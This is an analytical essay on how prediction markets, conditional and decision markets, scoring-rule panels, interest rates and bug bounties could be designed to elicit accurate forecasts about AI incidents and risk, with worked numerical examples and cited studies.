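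Prices may have stayed accurate when participation fell by more than three-quarters because ten informed traders were already present and a few small trades were enough to set a good price. Antweiler's model, which Maresca extended to fit the experiment, had predicted an error of about six points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, partly because distant events really are more uncertain. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why Intrade's 20-cent contracts paid off only 15% of the time. The large rise in participation is probably the more useful result for AI questions, where a three-quarters drop could leave no informed traders.

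### Bets that count only if a policy goes ahead

A regulator considering a rule, such as compulsory outside testing of AI models before release, wants to know how likely an incident is if the rule takes effect. A conditional market can put a price on that likelihood. The contracts pay as usual if the regulator adopts the rule; otherwise, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money.

The tester can then profit only if the regulator adopts the rule, so her expected gain is multiplied by the probability of adoption. If that probability is 5%, her expected gain falls from $12 to about 60 cents.

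She also has to wait for her refund. Moving the price from 10% to 15% takes $57, and a year's interest on that is $2.86, more than four times what she expects to gain. If she has to wait a year, she would pay at most 7.5 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 15 cents under the rule, so she would not correct a price of 10 cents.

A sponsor could restore the $12 by making b twenty times as large. This costs no more on average, because the exchange also refunds the sponsor 95% of the time. But the tester would have to put up $1,143 to move the price to 15%, and a year's interest on that is $57. Larger stakes therefore help only if the decision comes soon or the exchange pays interest. The exchange can also let a trader use the same deposit for bets in several conditional markets, since a rule cannot be both adopted and rejected. That helps a trader who sees errors to correct in more than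 one of them.

The problem is worst for policies that few people expect to succeed. If a mistaken price makes a good rule look useless, the regulator is less likely to adopt it, so traders have less reason to correct the price.

### Letting prices make the decision

In a decision market, the regulator compares conditional prices and adopts the policy that looks best. Robin Hanson has proposed choosing government policies this way. Decision markets create a new difficulty because a trader can affect which of her bets count.

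Suppose the regulator will adopt whichever of two rules has the lower market price for an incident. The prices imply a 10% chance of an incident under Rule A and 12% under Rule B. The tester agrees with the figure for A, but she knows of a flaw that makes the true chance under B 30%. If she corrects B's price, the regulator adopts A, the exchange cancels her bets on B and she earns nothing.

If she also pushes A's price up to 31% just before the decision, the regulator adopts B, the worse rule. The exchange cancels her bets on A, so the push costs her nothing, and she can expect to make about $115 from what she knows about B, with b at $1,000. Other traders could profit by correcting A's price, but only if they have time.

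The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of being adopted and scale the payments to match. The regulator might follow the prices 95% of the time and adopt the other rule 5% of the time, at random. Gains and losses on bets about a rule with a 5% chance of adoption would then be multiplied by twenty. The tester's expected profit on each rule would no longer depend on which one the prices favour. She could expect to earn $115 by correcting B's price honestly and to lose about $126 by pushing A's price to 31%.

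This works only if traders believe that the regulator will sometimes adopt the rule that looks worse. A regulator could reasonably do so when choosing which of a hundred models get an extra round of testing. It would be much harder to defend releasing a dangerous-looking model because of a random draw.

Conditional prices can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose a regulator pauses AI training whenever it sees a warning sign, and only then. Pausing after a warning halves the chance of an incident, from 40% to 20%. Without a warning, the chance is 5%. Accurate prices would be 20% if there is a pause and 5% if there isn't, so a careless reader would wrongly conclude that pausing makes an incident four times as likely. Random decisions solve this problem too. A less drastic remedy is for the regulator to publish everything it knows before trading ends, so that traders learn nothing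 new about the danger from its decision.

### When the winner cannot use the money

Someone who bets that humanity will go extinct loses her money if it survives and won't be alive to collect if it doesn't, so the price of yes contracts should be close to zero however likely people think extinction is.

Smaller catastrophes can cause the same problem if they close banks or bankrupt the exchange. If the tester thinks she has only a 50% chance of collecting after a disaster, a contract she would otherwise value at 15 cents is worth 7.5 cents to her. A disaster that leaves the financial system working can have the opposite effect. A dollar would matter more to people if the disaster made them poorer, so they may buy contracts beforehand as insurance and push the price above the true probability.

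Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that an asset's price depends on what it pays in each possible future and on how much investors would value an extra dollar in that future. That value is zero after extinction, and it might also be zero if AI made everyone so rich that nobody needed money.

They show that comparing two assets that pay on the same date cannot reveal the chance of either extreme, because both assets would be worthless in either case. The same reasoning applies to a contract that pays $1 in 2035 if some event has happened and a bond that pays $1 in 2035 regardless. Comparing their prices reveals only what investors believe about futures in which money still matters. More liquidity would not change this.

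### Payment in advance and nearer events

One workaround is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

Such a bet is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives, so whether it is worth taking depends partly on the interest rate for ordinary loans. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 2% above inflation would gain from Yudkowsky's terms only if they put the chance of doom above about 35%. For someone who would otherwise pay 5% above inflation, a 6% chance of doom would be enough.

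The stakes are small here too. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and a sceptic thinks it is 5%. The sceptic lends the tester $100, which would otherwise grow to $163 over ten years at 5% interest. He wants at least $171 back if they survive, and she will agree to repay up to $192. If they settle on $181, each expects to gain about $9 in ten years, worth less than $6 today.

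The sceptic also has to consider that she might lose her job or refuse to repay him. If he puts that risk at 10%, he needs about $191 back, which leaves them almost nothing to bargain over. She could deposit the repayment as security, but then she couldn't spend the money before the catastrophe, which was the reason for paying her first.

Another approach is to bet on events that would come sooner and leave people able to collect their winnings. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, for example, proposes contracts on employment and AI capabilities. If traders expected capabilities to improve quickly but employment to change slowly, the difference would be informative.

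For catastrophic risk, somebody still has to judge how the nearer event relates to the disaster. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI passes some dangerous threshold, and a disaster is 20% likely if it does and 2% likely if it doesn't. The overall risk is 7.4%. If a trader shows that the 30% should be 40%, the estimate of overall risk rises to 9.2%, and the market on the threshold pays her. If the 20% should be 40%, the overall risk is 13.4%, but nobody earns anything from that market by pointing this out.

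### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect from AI?

A bond market might already contain information about extinction risk that a bet on extinction cannot bring out. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People have less reason to save now if they expect such AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. Lenders then become scarcer, and real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise.

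In the simplest version of the theory, the real rate is roughly

impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 2, a one-point rise in the annual chance of extinction has the same effect as half a point of extra growth. Chow and colleagues present evidence that real rates do rise with expected growth, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys covering 89 countries. They consider share prices a poorer guide, because faster growth could raise future profits while higher interest rates made those profits worth less today. Critics doubt that people who fear extinction actually save less.

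Bonds have a practical advantage over prediction markets because an investor can profit before the catastrophe. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about 25%, so an investor who had bet against $100,000 of these bonds would make about $25,000. But that profit depends on other investors becoming alarmed, or more optimistic about growth, while there is still time to spend it. The investor could also lose money if yields fall for a reason unrelated to AI.

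Real interest rates were low in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded, in an essay that preceded their paper, that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used a 30-year real rate of 1.6% as evidence that human-level AI was not close.

That premise no longer holds. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported 30-year US real yields of around 3% in August, near their highest in 18 years. By the formula, a 1.4-point increase could mean an extra 1.4% annual chance of extinction or 0.7 points of extra growth. It could also mean neither, since the formula leaves out the supply of bonds. Investors told Robertson that a leading cause was heavy borrowing by technology companies, on top of government deficits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies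 had already issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, twice as much as in all of 2025.

Other analysts explain the recent rise in long-term yields differently. The News International reported an estimate by the bank ING that AI accounted for about a fifth of the rise, mostly through expectations of growth. A strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) also pointed to growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government debt, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. This is some evidence against explanations based on AI, though it covers only one week.

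Andrews and Farboodi looked for a clearer signal in bond yields in the weeks around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, they should have risen if the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

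Under the simple theory, an average release would lower expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. When an early version of the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite, that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it.

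The falling yields have several possible explanations. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise US tax revenue much more than spending and so make government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. Alternatively, the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save a large share of their income and buy bonds with it. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They also cite a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves.

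US government bonds trade in one of the most liquid markets in the world, so low stakes are not the difficulty here. But a bond price combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about deficits, inflation and much else, and investors can profit by correcting the price without anyone learning which belief was wrong. Even if an analyst could isolate the part due to AI, a higher real rate could mean that investors expect AI to make them rich or that they expect it to kill them.

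## How subsidies change the incentive to correct

With b at $1,000, the tester could expect to earn $12 by moving a price from 10% to 15%, but it would cost her $200 in time and trouble. Her expected gain is proportional to b, so a sponsor who wants her to trade has to raise b to about $16,350. The sponsor funds the larger gain, since traders' profits from an automated market maker come out of the sponsor's money.

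The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price all the way to the right answer. If the market opens at a price of p and the event happens, the sponsor can lose up to b × ln(1/p). The table shows how large b must be to make various corrections worth $200, and how much the sponsor could then lose.

| Correction worth $200 | b | Cash the trader must put up | Worst loss if the market opens at 50% | Worst loss if it opens at 10% |
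|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12.5% | $61,700 | $1,740 | $42,700 | $142,000 |
| 10% to 15% | $16,350 | $930 | $11,300 | $37,600 |
| 10% to 20% | $4,500 | $530 | $3,100 | $10,400 |
| 10% to 30% | $1,300 | $330 | $900 | $3,000 |

### Worst losses and average losses

The sponsor has to be able to pay the worst loss, but the average loss can be much smaller. Suppose the market opens at 10%, the tester is right that the chance is 15%, and trading stops once she has moved the price. The sponsor then loses an average of $200 to her. If trading continues until everyone knows the answer, somebody will push the price to 0 or 100%, and the average loss rises to about $7,100. The extra $6,900 goes to people who trade quickly on the news.

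Opening the market at the best public estimate costs the sponsor less on average than opening at 50%, though it requires a larger reserve. Opening at 50% limits the loss to $11,300, but if everybody already knows that the chance is near 10%, the first trader to move the price there can expect about $4,200 for telling the sponsor nothing new. If trading then continues until the answer is known, the sponsor loses the full $11,300 whichever way the question resolves.

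For a hundred questions that open at 10%, the sponsor could lose almost $3.8 million, but only if all hundred incidents happened. If each incident has a 15% chance and they are independent, the sponsor loses about $711,000 on average when trading stays open to the end, and a $1 million reserve would be enough about 99% of the time. Assuming independence is risky, since a flaw in one widely used model could cause several incidents at once. If the sponsor could stop trading before any answers came out, the same corrections would cost $20,000 on average.

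That is easy for a question about a scheduled announcement but hard for one about an incident that could happen any day. Order books partly avoid the problem. Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, point out that the major platforms now use them and that traders with standing orders can cancel or revise them when news arrives. The price can then move without a trade. An automated market maker's price moves only when somebody trades against it, so its sponsor pays even for news that everyone is about to read.

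A bigger reward for being first can also start a wasteful race. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives the example of people who attend tennis matches to send out scores a few seconds ahead of the broadcast. The US Open ejected 20 of them. In one of the paper's models, each extra dollar of effort raises a trader's chance of finding the answer by the same amount, and only the first to report it earns anything. When two or more traders compete, their combined spending equals the full value of the answer.

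They also find that traders can have a reason to delay when an event is rare. Suppose an event has a 2% chance and each trader's clue is right 80% of the time. A single clue hardly changes the estimate, and the third report improves the score more than the first or second, so a trader who expects to be first does better to wait. To remedy this, they propose one market with a single deadline that gives every honest participant the same expected reward, and another that pays people for the value of what they add.

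### Deeper markets need richer traders

A b of $16,350 makes the tester's correction worthwhile only if she can put up $934, which she thinks she has an 85% chance of losing. With $100, she can move the price only from 10% to about 10.5%, and she can expect to make $46. If b were $1,000, $100 would be more than enough to move the price to 15%.

Raising b further would not help her much. Even if the sponsor offered unlimited contracts at 10 cents, her $100 would buy only a thousand, worth $150 by her estimate. Her expected profit would be at most $50, which would still not cover her $200 cost.

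Caution has a similar effect. A cautious trader might have $1,000 in total, value every doubling of it equally and believe the probability is 15%. She would move the price to about 12.4% if b were $1,000, but only to 10.3% if b were $16,350.

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) separates this problem from two others. Sampling error arises because traders have incomplete information, so even the price they would reach by trading among themselves can be wrong. It shrinks as more traders with independent information join. Market-maker bias is the difference between the price traders would reach among themselves and the price at which they stop trading with the market-making program. Convergence error is the remaining error, which arises because the price has not settled yet.

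The bias grows with b. In the model, an LMSR program has the same effect on the final price as an extra trader who believes the opening price and never learns anything. The price settles where

log-odds = (b × opening log-odds + T × traders' log-odds) / (b + T)

Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and T is the traders' combined risk tolerance in dollars. The cautious trader with $1,000 has a tolerance of roughly $1,000. Suppose every trader believes 15% and the market opens at 10%. If T equals b, the price settles at 12.3%. If T is ten times b, it reaches 14.5%, and if T is a tenth of b, it reaches only 10.4%. With b at $16,350, reaching 14.5% would take traders with a combined tolerance of about $163,500.

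A larger b reduces convergence error. When b is small, each purchase moves the price so much that the trader soon stops, and the price jumps towards the opinion of whoever traded last. Traders then need many rounds to build up the positions they want. Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders in a market with five possible outcomes. Markets with larger values of b had less combined error from bias and slow convergence after a few trades, but markets with smaller values had less after many trades. They suggest setting b in proportion to the cash that traders are willing to spend.

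A market on AI safety will probably have few trades, which favours a large b, and traders with little cash, which favours a small one. The model also assumes that everyone is already trading and paid nothing to enter, so it leaves out the sponsor's main reason for raising b, which is to make entry worthwhile. If b is large enough for the tester to recover her $200, she may not have enough money to move the price to 15%. The sponsor could give her a stake to trade with, but if she keeps the winnings and the sponsor bears the losses, she has a reason to keep buying after the price passes 15%.

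Combining related questions can reduce the subsidy. A single LMSR market on which of eight companies will have the next serious incident, starting at equal prices, can lose b × ln 8, or about $34,000 with b at $16,350. Eight separate yes-or-no markets with the same bias could lose between $45,000 and $91,000, according to formulas from Dudík and colleagues. They would need between half and twice as many trades as the single market to become equally accurate.

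A provider who hopes to profit also has to choose a moderate depth. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) models an LMSR next to an order book. In that model, the provider's losses on one kind of order grow in proportion to depth, while its earnings on another kind level off, so the provider does poorly in both very shallow and very deep markets.

### Paying people to leave orders

An automated market maker's subsidy goes to traders who improve the price, while daily liquidity rewards go to anyone who leaves standing orders, even at bad prices. One trader wanted rewards of $30 a day for each AI market on Polymarket, which comes to $10,950 over a year. That is close to the most a sponsor could lose on a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market that opens at 50% with the liquidity parameter b set to $16,350. But the sponsor of the rewards spends the whole amount even if the market produces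 no new information.

The tester benefits from these rewards only indirectly. If the rewards lead somebody to offer a few thousand contracts at 11 cents, she can buy them. Those making the offers must expect the rewards to exceed their losses to traders like her, and they can withdraw the offers as soon as they suspect she is trading. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* warns that narrower spreads may help slow traders least when news breaks. The paper uses artificial data with this prediction built in, but the tester, who trades once a year, is certainly a slow trader.

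In small markets, the subsidy may also go to very few people. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active suppliers of standing orders, but one to three accounts dominated some of the thin and specialised ones. Small pots concentrate the money further because Polymarket doesn't pay out rewards of less than $1. In a market with $5 a day in rewards, someone with no other rewards needs at least a fifth of the pot to receive anything.

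Some people collect rewards without intending to trade. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes a scheme in which they post an order, let it accumulate a reward score, and make the trade fail as soon as somebody accepts. About $13,400 in liquidity rewards went to 1,567 addresses that had carried out attacks of this general type. One address blocked 466 trades in three days, completed none and still received $4,426. The $13,400 is less than Polymarket once spent on rewards in a single day, so these attacks hardly threaten the whole programme. In a thin AI market, though, one such account could supply most of the offers, and the tester would discover that they weren't real only when she tried to buy.

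The *Liquidity Rewards Program* at Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's AI models, rewards orders for at least 10 contracts that are present in at least half of the exchange's checks. It counts only up to 250 contracts per order, and pays 1.5 times as much to people who offer both to buy and to sell. These rules discourage token orders and orders posted only briefly, but they don't ensure that an order is useful, since it can be up to 10 cents from the middle of the market. If the middle is 10 cents, an offer to sell at 19 cents would qualify, but the tester would never accept it.

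### Liquidity that adjusts itself

A sponsor could also let the program change its own depth. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines several automated market makers of different depths and changes their weights after every trade. Deeper ones gain weight when trades are moving the price too far, and shallower ones gain weight when the sponsor has too much at risk. An earlier design could only get deeper as trading volume grew, but this one can also become shallower again.

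Changing the pricing formula while a market is running could let traders make riskless profits at the sponsor's expense, so the program charges a fee to prevent this. The sponsor's worst loss is limited to somewhat more than that of the most expensive market maker in the mix. But the fee can make very small trades unprofitable, which creates another no-trade region.

In simulations, the program made the market deeper during sustained trading. This suits a market that already has traders, but a quiet market has no trades for the program to learn from, and the tester needs to see a large reward before she makes the first one. Unless the sponsor makes the market deep from the start, the program may increase the reward only after she has decided not to trade.

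### Prizes for the best forecaster

A sponsor can ignore liquidity and give a prize to whoever has the best record, but this gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 20 forecasters all believe that an event has a 15% chance, and whoever gives the most accurate forecast wins $1,000, split equally if there is a tie. If everyone else says 15%, any one forecaster can say 14% and have an 85% chance of winning the whole prize. The stable outcome is for 17 of them to say 0% and three to say 100%. Each then has the same expected prize of $50, and nobody reports what they believe. The average of their answers is still 15%, but only because they all agreed at the start.

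Prizes for a record over many questions reduce this problem, because a wild guess on one question matters less, but they may still reward the wrong person. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament of 100 questions in which a forecaster whose typical error is 10 points has about a 75% chance of beating one whose typical error is 15 points. Yet the winner of a tournament with many contestants is often not among the most accurate. Less accurate forecasters have more variable scores, and with enough of them, some will get lucky. A sponsor who gave the winner more weight next time would partly be rewarding luck.

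### Paying a panel to do the research

The sponsor could instead choose a few people who are likely to know the answer and pay each of them under a scoring rule. They would not need a trading partner, an account or their own money. The Brier score is a poor choice because it pays little for small improvements. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research when payments cannot be negative or exceed a fixed maximum.

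Suppose the published estimate is 10% and a tester can spend $200 on tests that are equally likely to change her estimate to 5% or 15%. If the sponsor pays her according to her Brier score, the maximum payment must be at least $80,000 to make the tests worthwhile for her, compared with $7,200 under the best scoring rule.

This rule amounts to a choice between two bets. One pays $7,200 only if the incident happens, and the other pays $800 only if it doesn't. If the chance of an incident is 10%, each bet is worth $720 on average. If the tests raise her estimate to 15%, the first bet is worth $1,080, and if they lower it to 5%, the second is worth $760. By running the tests before she chooses, she can expect $920, which is $200 more than she can expect if she chooses without them.

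A graph of her expected pay against her estimate is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the published estimate, so her reward for moving away from that number grows in proportion to the size of the change, not its square. This removes the flat maximum at the published estimate, where it does the most harm. To set the bets, the sponsor needs to know only the starting estimate, not what the research might reveal.

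The rule has two drawbacks. First, the tester gets $720 on average for doing no research, so a hundred forecasts like this would cost the sponsor $92,000 and produce $20,000 of extra incentive. A market avoids this by making her risk her own money. Second, her report reveals only whether her estimate is above or below 10%. If she believes 15%, she is paid the same whether she reports 15% or 60%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a stricter rule makes her exact estimate the best answer, but the incentive to report 15% rather than 20% would then be weak again.

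For a question that starts at 50%, *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives the maximum payment as 2c/p, where c is the cost of research and p is the probability that it reveals the answer. Research that costs $200 and succeeds one time in five would need a maximum payment of $2,000.

These calculations assume that forecasters care only about their average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that risk-averse forecasters may misreport their beliefs. Suppose a Brier-type rule pays up to $100 and an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% earns her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% earns her $75 either way, which she will prefer if she is cautious enough.

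If the sponsor knows how cautious the forecaster is, it can adjust the payments, and the best rule still treats all reports above the starting estimate alike. Liu and Saona prove that if the sponsor doesn't know, a rule with fixed payments that makes honest reporting her best choice at every level of caution can reveal little more than whether the event is more likely than not. Such a rule would not separate 10% from 15%. They also discuss paying by lottery, where the score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. She then has only two possible results, and even a cautious person wants the highest chance of the better one.

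### Markets against polls

Panels would be a poor alternative to markets if their forecasts were much less accurate than market prices. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two using a geopolitical forecasting tournament with over 2,400 participants and 261 events. They randomly assigned people either to trade in a market, where they competed on earnings, or to state probabilities, where they competed on Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But team forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence.

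The polls had their largest advantage early in long-running questions. This would be expected if traders avoid distant payoffs, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. Many questions about AI risk are also long-running. But the teams had up to 15 members and long records that could be used to weight their forecasts, and a panel of six safety testers would have neither.

Evidence from scientific replication slightly favours markets over surveys. *Predicting replicability* (2021) combines four projects in which people forecast whether 103 published findings would hold up. Market forecasts were correct for 75 of the findings and survey forecasts for 68.

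A sponsor can run a market and also ask traders for their probabilities. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade on geopolitical events and state their own probabilities. Combining the two gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so the participants knew things that their trades had not revealed. Adding a box for probabilities to the trading page would cost the sponsor almost nothing. A tester who thinks the probability is 15% might enter it there even if correcting a 10% price isn't worth the effort of trading.

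### Which part of a market to improve first

Money that a sponsor spends on liquidity can't be spent on research or on settling questions correctly. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a sponsor with 400 units of money for all three. The sponsor can open up to 60 markets, each on whether a dataset will be released within 12 days. Thirty traders each have private clues about some of the markets, and a paid monitor looks for public evidence. The researchers scored each design by how much the final prices improved on the opening ones, with a penalty for every question settled wrongly.

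They then made each part of the market ideal, one after another, in different orders. Ideal liquidity raised the score by 0.37 when it was added first but lowered it by 0.03 when it was added last. Ideal information raised the score by only 0.09 when added first and by 0.33 when added last. This is probably because better evidence helps little until traders can act on it, and once they can, evidence is what they lack. A sponsor who tested only one improvement could therefore badly misjudge its value.

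In the simulation, a market maker that tried only to limit its losses chose the smallest b available. A monitor paid for every report posted many copies of old evidence, and the number of wrongly settled questions per run rose from 0.80 to 2.22. Paying only for new evidence avoided this.

Chen and colleagues chose all the numbers themselves and say that the results indicate the direction of effects, not their size. The larger omission for the tester is that all 30 participants were already in the market and got their private clues for free. The simulation can show that liquidity helps existing traders act on what they know, but not that it would persuade her to start trading. In a market with no informed traders, recruitment or paid research might need to come before liquidity rather than after it.

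### A few deep markets or many shallow ones

Suppose a sponsor has $376,000 to cover its worst-case losses and every market opens at 10%. It can run ten markets with b at $16,350 or a hundred with b at $1,635. If trading costs informed people $200, a price that stays at 10% in one of the ten markets suggests that their estimates are between about 6% and 15%. In one of the hundred markets, their estimates could be anywhere from 0 to almost 28%.

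The ten deep markets are better if the sponsor knows which questions matter and small errors would change a decision. But a shallow market still pays about $510 for correcting a price from 10% to 40%, so a hundred shallow markets would catch large errors on ninety questions that the ten deep markets leave out. The shallow markets are therefore better for a first look at subjects with no careful published estimate.

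Shallow markets also work better when the same knowledge applies to several of them. Each market pays the tester only $20 for a five-point correction, but if her tests apply to 20 related markets, she can expect $400, and she has to open an account and move her money only once. If the same subsidy were spread over 20 unrelated subjects, 20 different experts could each expect only $20, and none of them would trade.

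With a panel, the sponsor can let forecasters decide where to concentrate the money. Suppose there are a hundred questions, all starting at 50%, and a forecaster's research has a 1% chance of answering each one. If the sponsor divides a maximum payment of $10,000 equally among the questions, the forecaster can expect to gain $50 from the research. If she can instead do the research and then choose the one question the sponsor will score, she can expect about $3,170. Li and colleagues show that this kind of rule can outperform separate scoring by a factor that grows without limit as the number of questions increases. However, the forecaster will choose the question she is surest about, which may not be one the sponsor cares about.

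## When a bounty is large enough to bring in a report

A bounty also lets the expert choose where to look, but she earns nothing unless she finds something. Suppose the tester considers spending two weeks, worth $8,000 at her usual rate, looking for a way past a model's safeguards. She gives herself a 20% chance of finding one. If she does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody else has reported it first and an 80% chance that the company will accept her report. The search is worth her time only if

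reward × chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first × chance of acceptance > cost of the work

Her overall chance of being paid is 11.2%, so the reward has to exceed about $71,400 to be worth her time on average. Even then, she would work two weeks for nothing eight times out of nine, so a cautious person would want more.

Now suppose she has already come across the flaw while testing the model for a client who doesn't mind her reporting it. She only has to write it up, which takes three hours and costs her $300. With the same chances of being first and of acceptance, any reward above $536 is enough. The reward a company must offer therefore depends heavily on whether somebody has already found the flaw. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, put the median payment on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, at $800, which would be enough for her to write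 up a flaw she had already found but not to search for one.

A bounty pays in full if a report meets its criteria and nothing if the report narrowly misses them, whereas a market pays less for correcting a smaller error.

### Rivals, old programmes and rejected reports

Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If ten hunters are equally likely to be first, the tester's chance of being paid falls from 70% to 10%, and the reward she needs rises to $500,000. In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), each hunter puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows, because each is less likely to be paid. Slow repairs make this worse because, as Sridhar and Ng point out, other people can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it, and all but the first will have worked without pay.

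Flaws also become harder to find as hunters report the easy ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that valid reports peaked within weeks of a launch, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the launch. On that curve, a programme receives about a fifth as many valid reports in its 52nd week as in its first. Later finds paid more on average, but not enough to offset the lower chance of success, so hunters moved to newer programmes. This decline may matter less to AI companies because they replace their models often, though a flaw that survives from one model to the next is likely to be hard to find.

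Maillart and colleagues also found that doubling the number of hunters more than doubled the number of bugs. Each person seems to bring different skills and soon runs out of bugs to find, so a company gains more from attracting new people than from keeping the same people searching.

A hunter can report a real flaw and still earn nothing. Google may close a report because its own engineers already knew about the problem, or because it has decided to accept the risk, and the hunter can't check either beforehand. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 159 hunters rated unresponsive companies and disputes over reports as the greatest difficulties in their work. In one such dispute, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and reviewers declined to pay without proof that the keys worked, which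 GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack.

### Google triples its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Given the tester's chances of earning it, the old reward was worth about $3,500 to her on average and the new one about $11,300, so only the new one would justify two weeks of searching.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the reports that arrived before and after the change in rewards, using data from January 2023 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they counted 957 confirmed vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes, on abuse and open-source software, whose posted rewards stayed the same.

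In the table, "high merit" reports are those that Google's reviewers judged to be of exceptional quality. The elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment, so an elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs.

| Bugs | Per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
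|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| All, comparison programmes | 14.9 → 16.5 | $1,783 → $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The total rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, and high-merit bugs tripled. Bugs rose proportionally most in Google's most sensitive products, from about one every three months to more than three a month. The elasticity there was 7.24, but the interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4 because there were so few bugs. The share of bugs in ordinary Google products fell by about half, so some hunters had probably switched to better-paid targets.

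The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but several of those who joined after the change found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of these people had come from another Google programme. Hunters who had taken part before the change also found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hunter. Incidental hunters notice a bug while using a product and report it if the payment is worth the effort. Professionals choose what to search partly by how much it pays. These two kinds correspond to the tester's two situations, which have thresholds of $536 and $71,400.

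It is less clear how much of the increase the higher rewards caused. The researchers tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found a statistically significant one of 2.3 extra bugs a month in the most sensitive products. The jump in high-merit bugs just missed statistical significance, and for all bugs together the data were consistent with anything from a drop of 8 a month to a rise of 28. This test may miss the effect of higher rewards, since a difficult bug can take months to find.

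Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, with similar rewards and its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in high-merit bugs and in the most sensitive products remained. The researchers knew of no major changes in rival companies' rewards during the period, but they couldn't rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of bugs to find.

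The elasticities are even less certain than their intervals indicate. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards hadn't changed. The average evidently depends on which bugs people find as well as on what the company offers, and the same must be true of the main programme.

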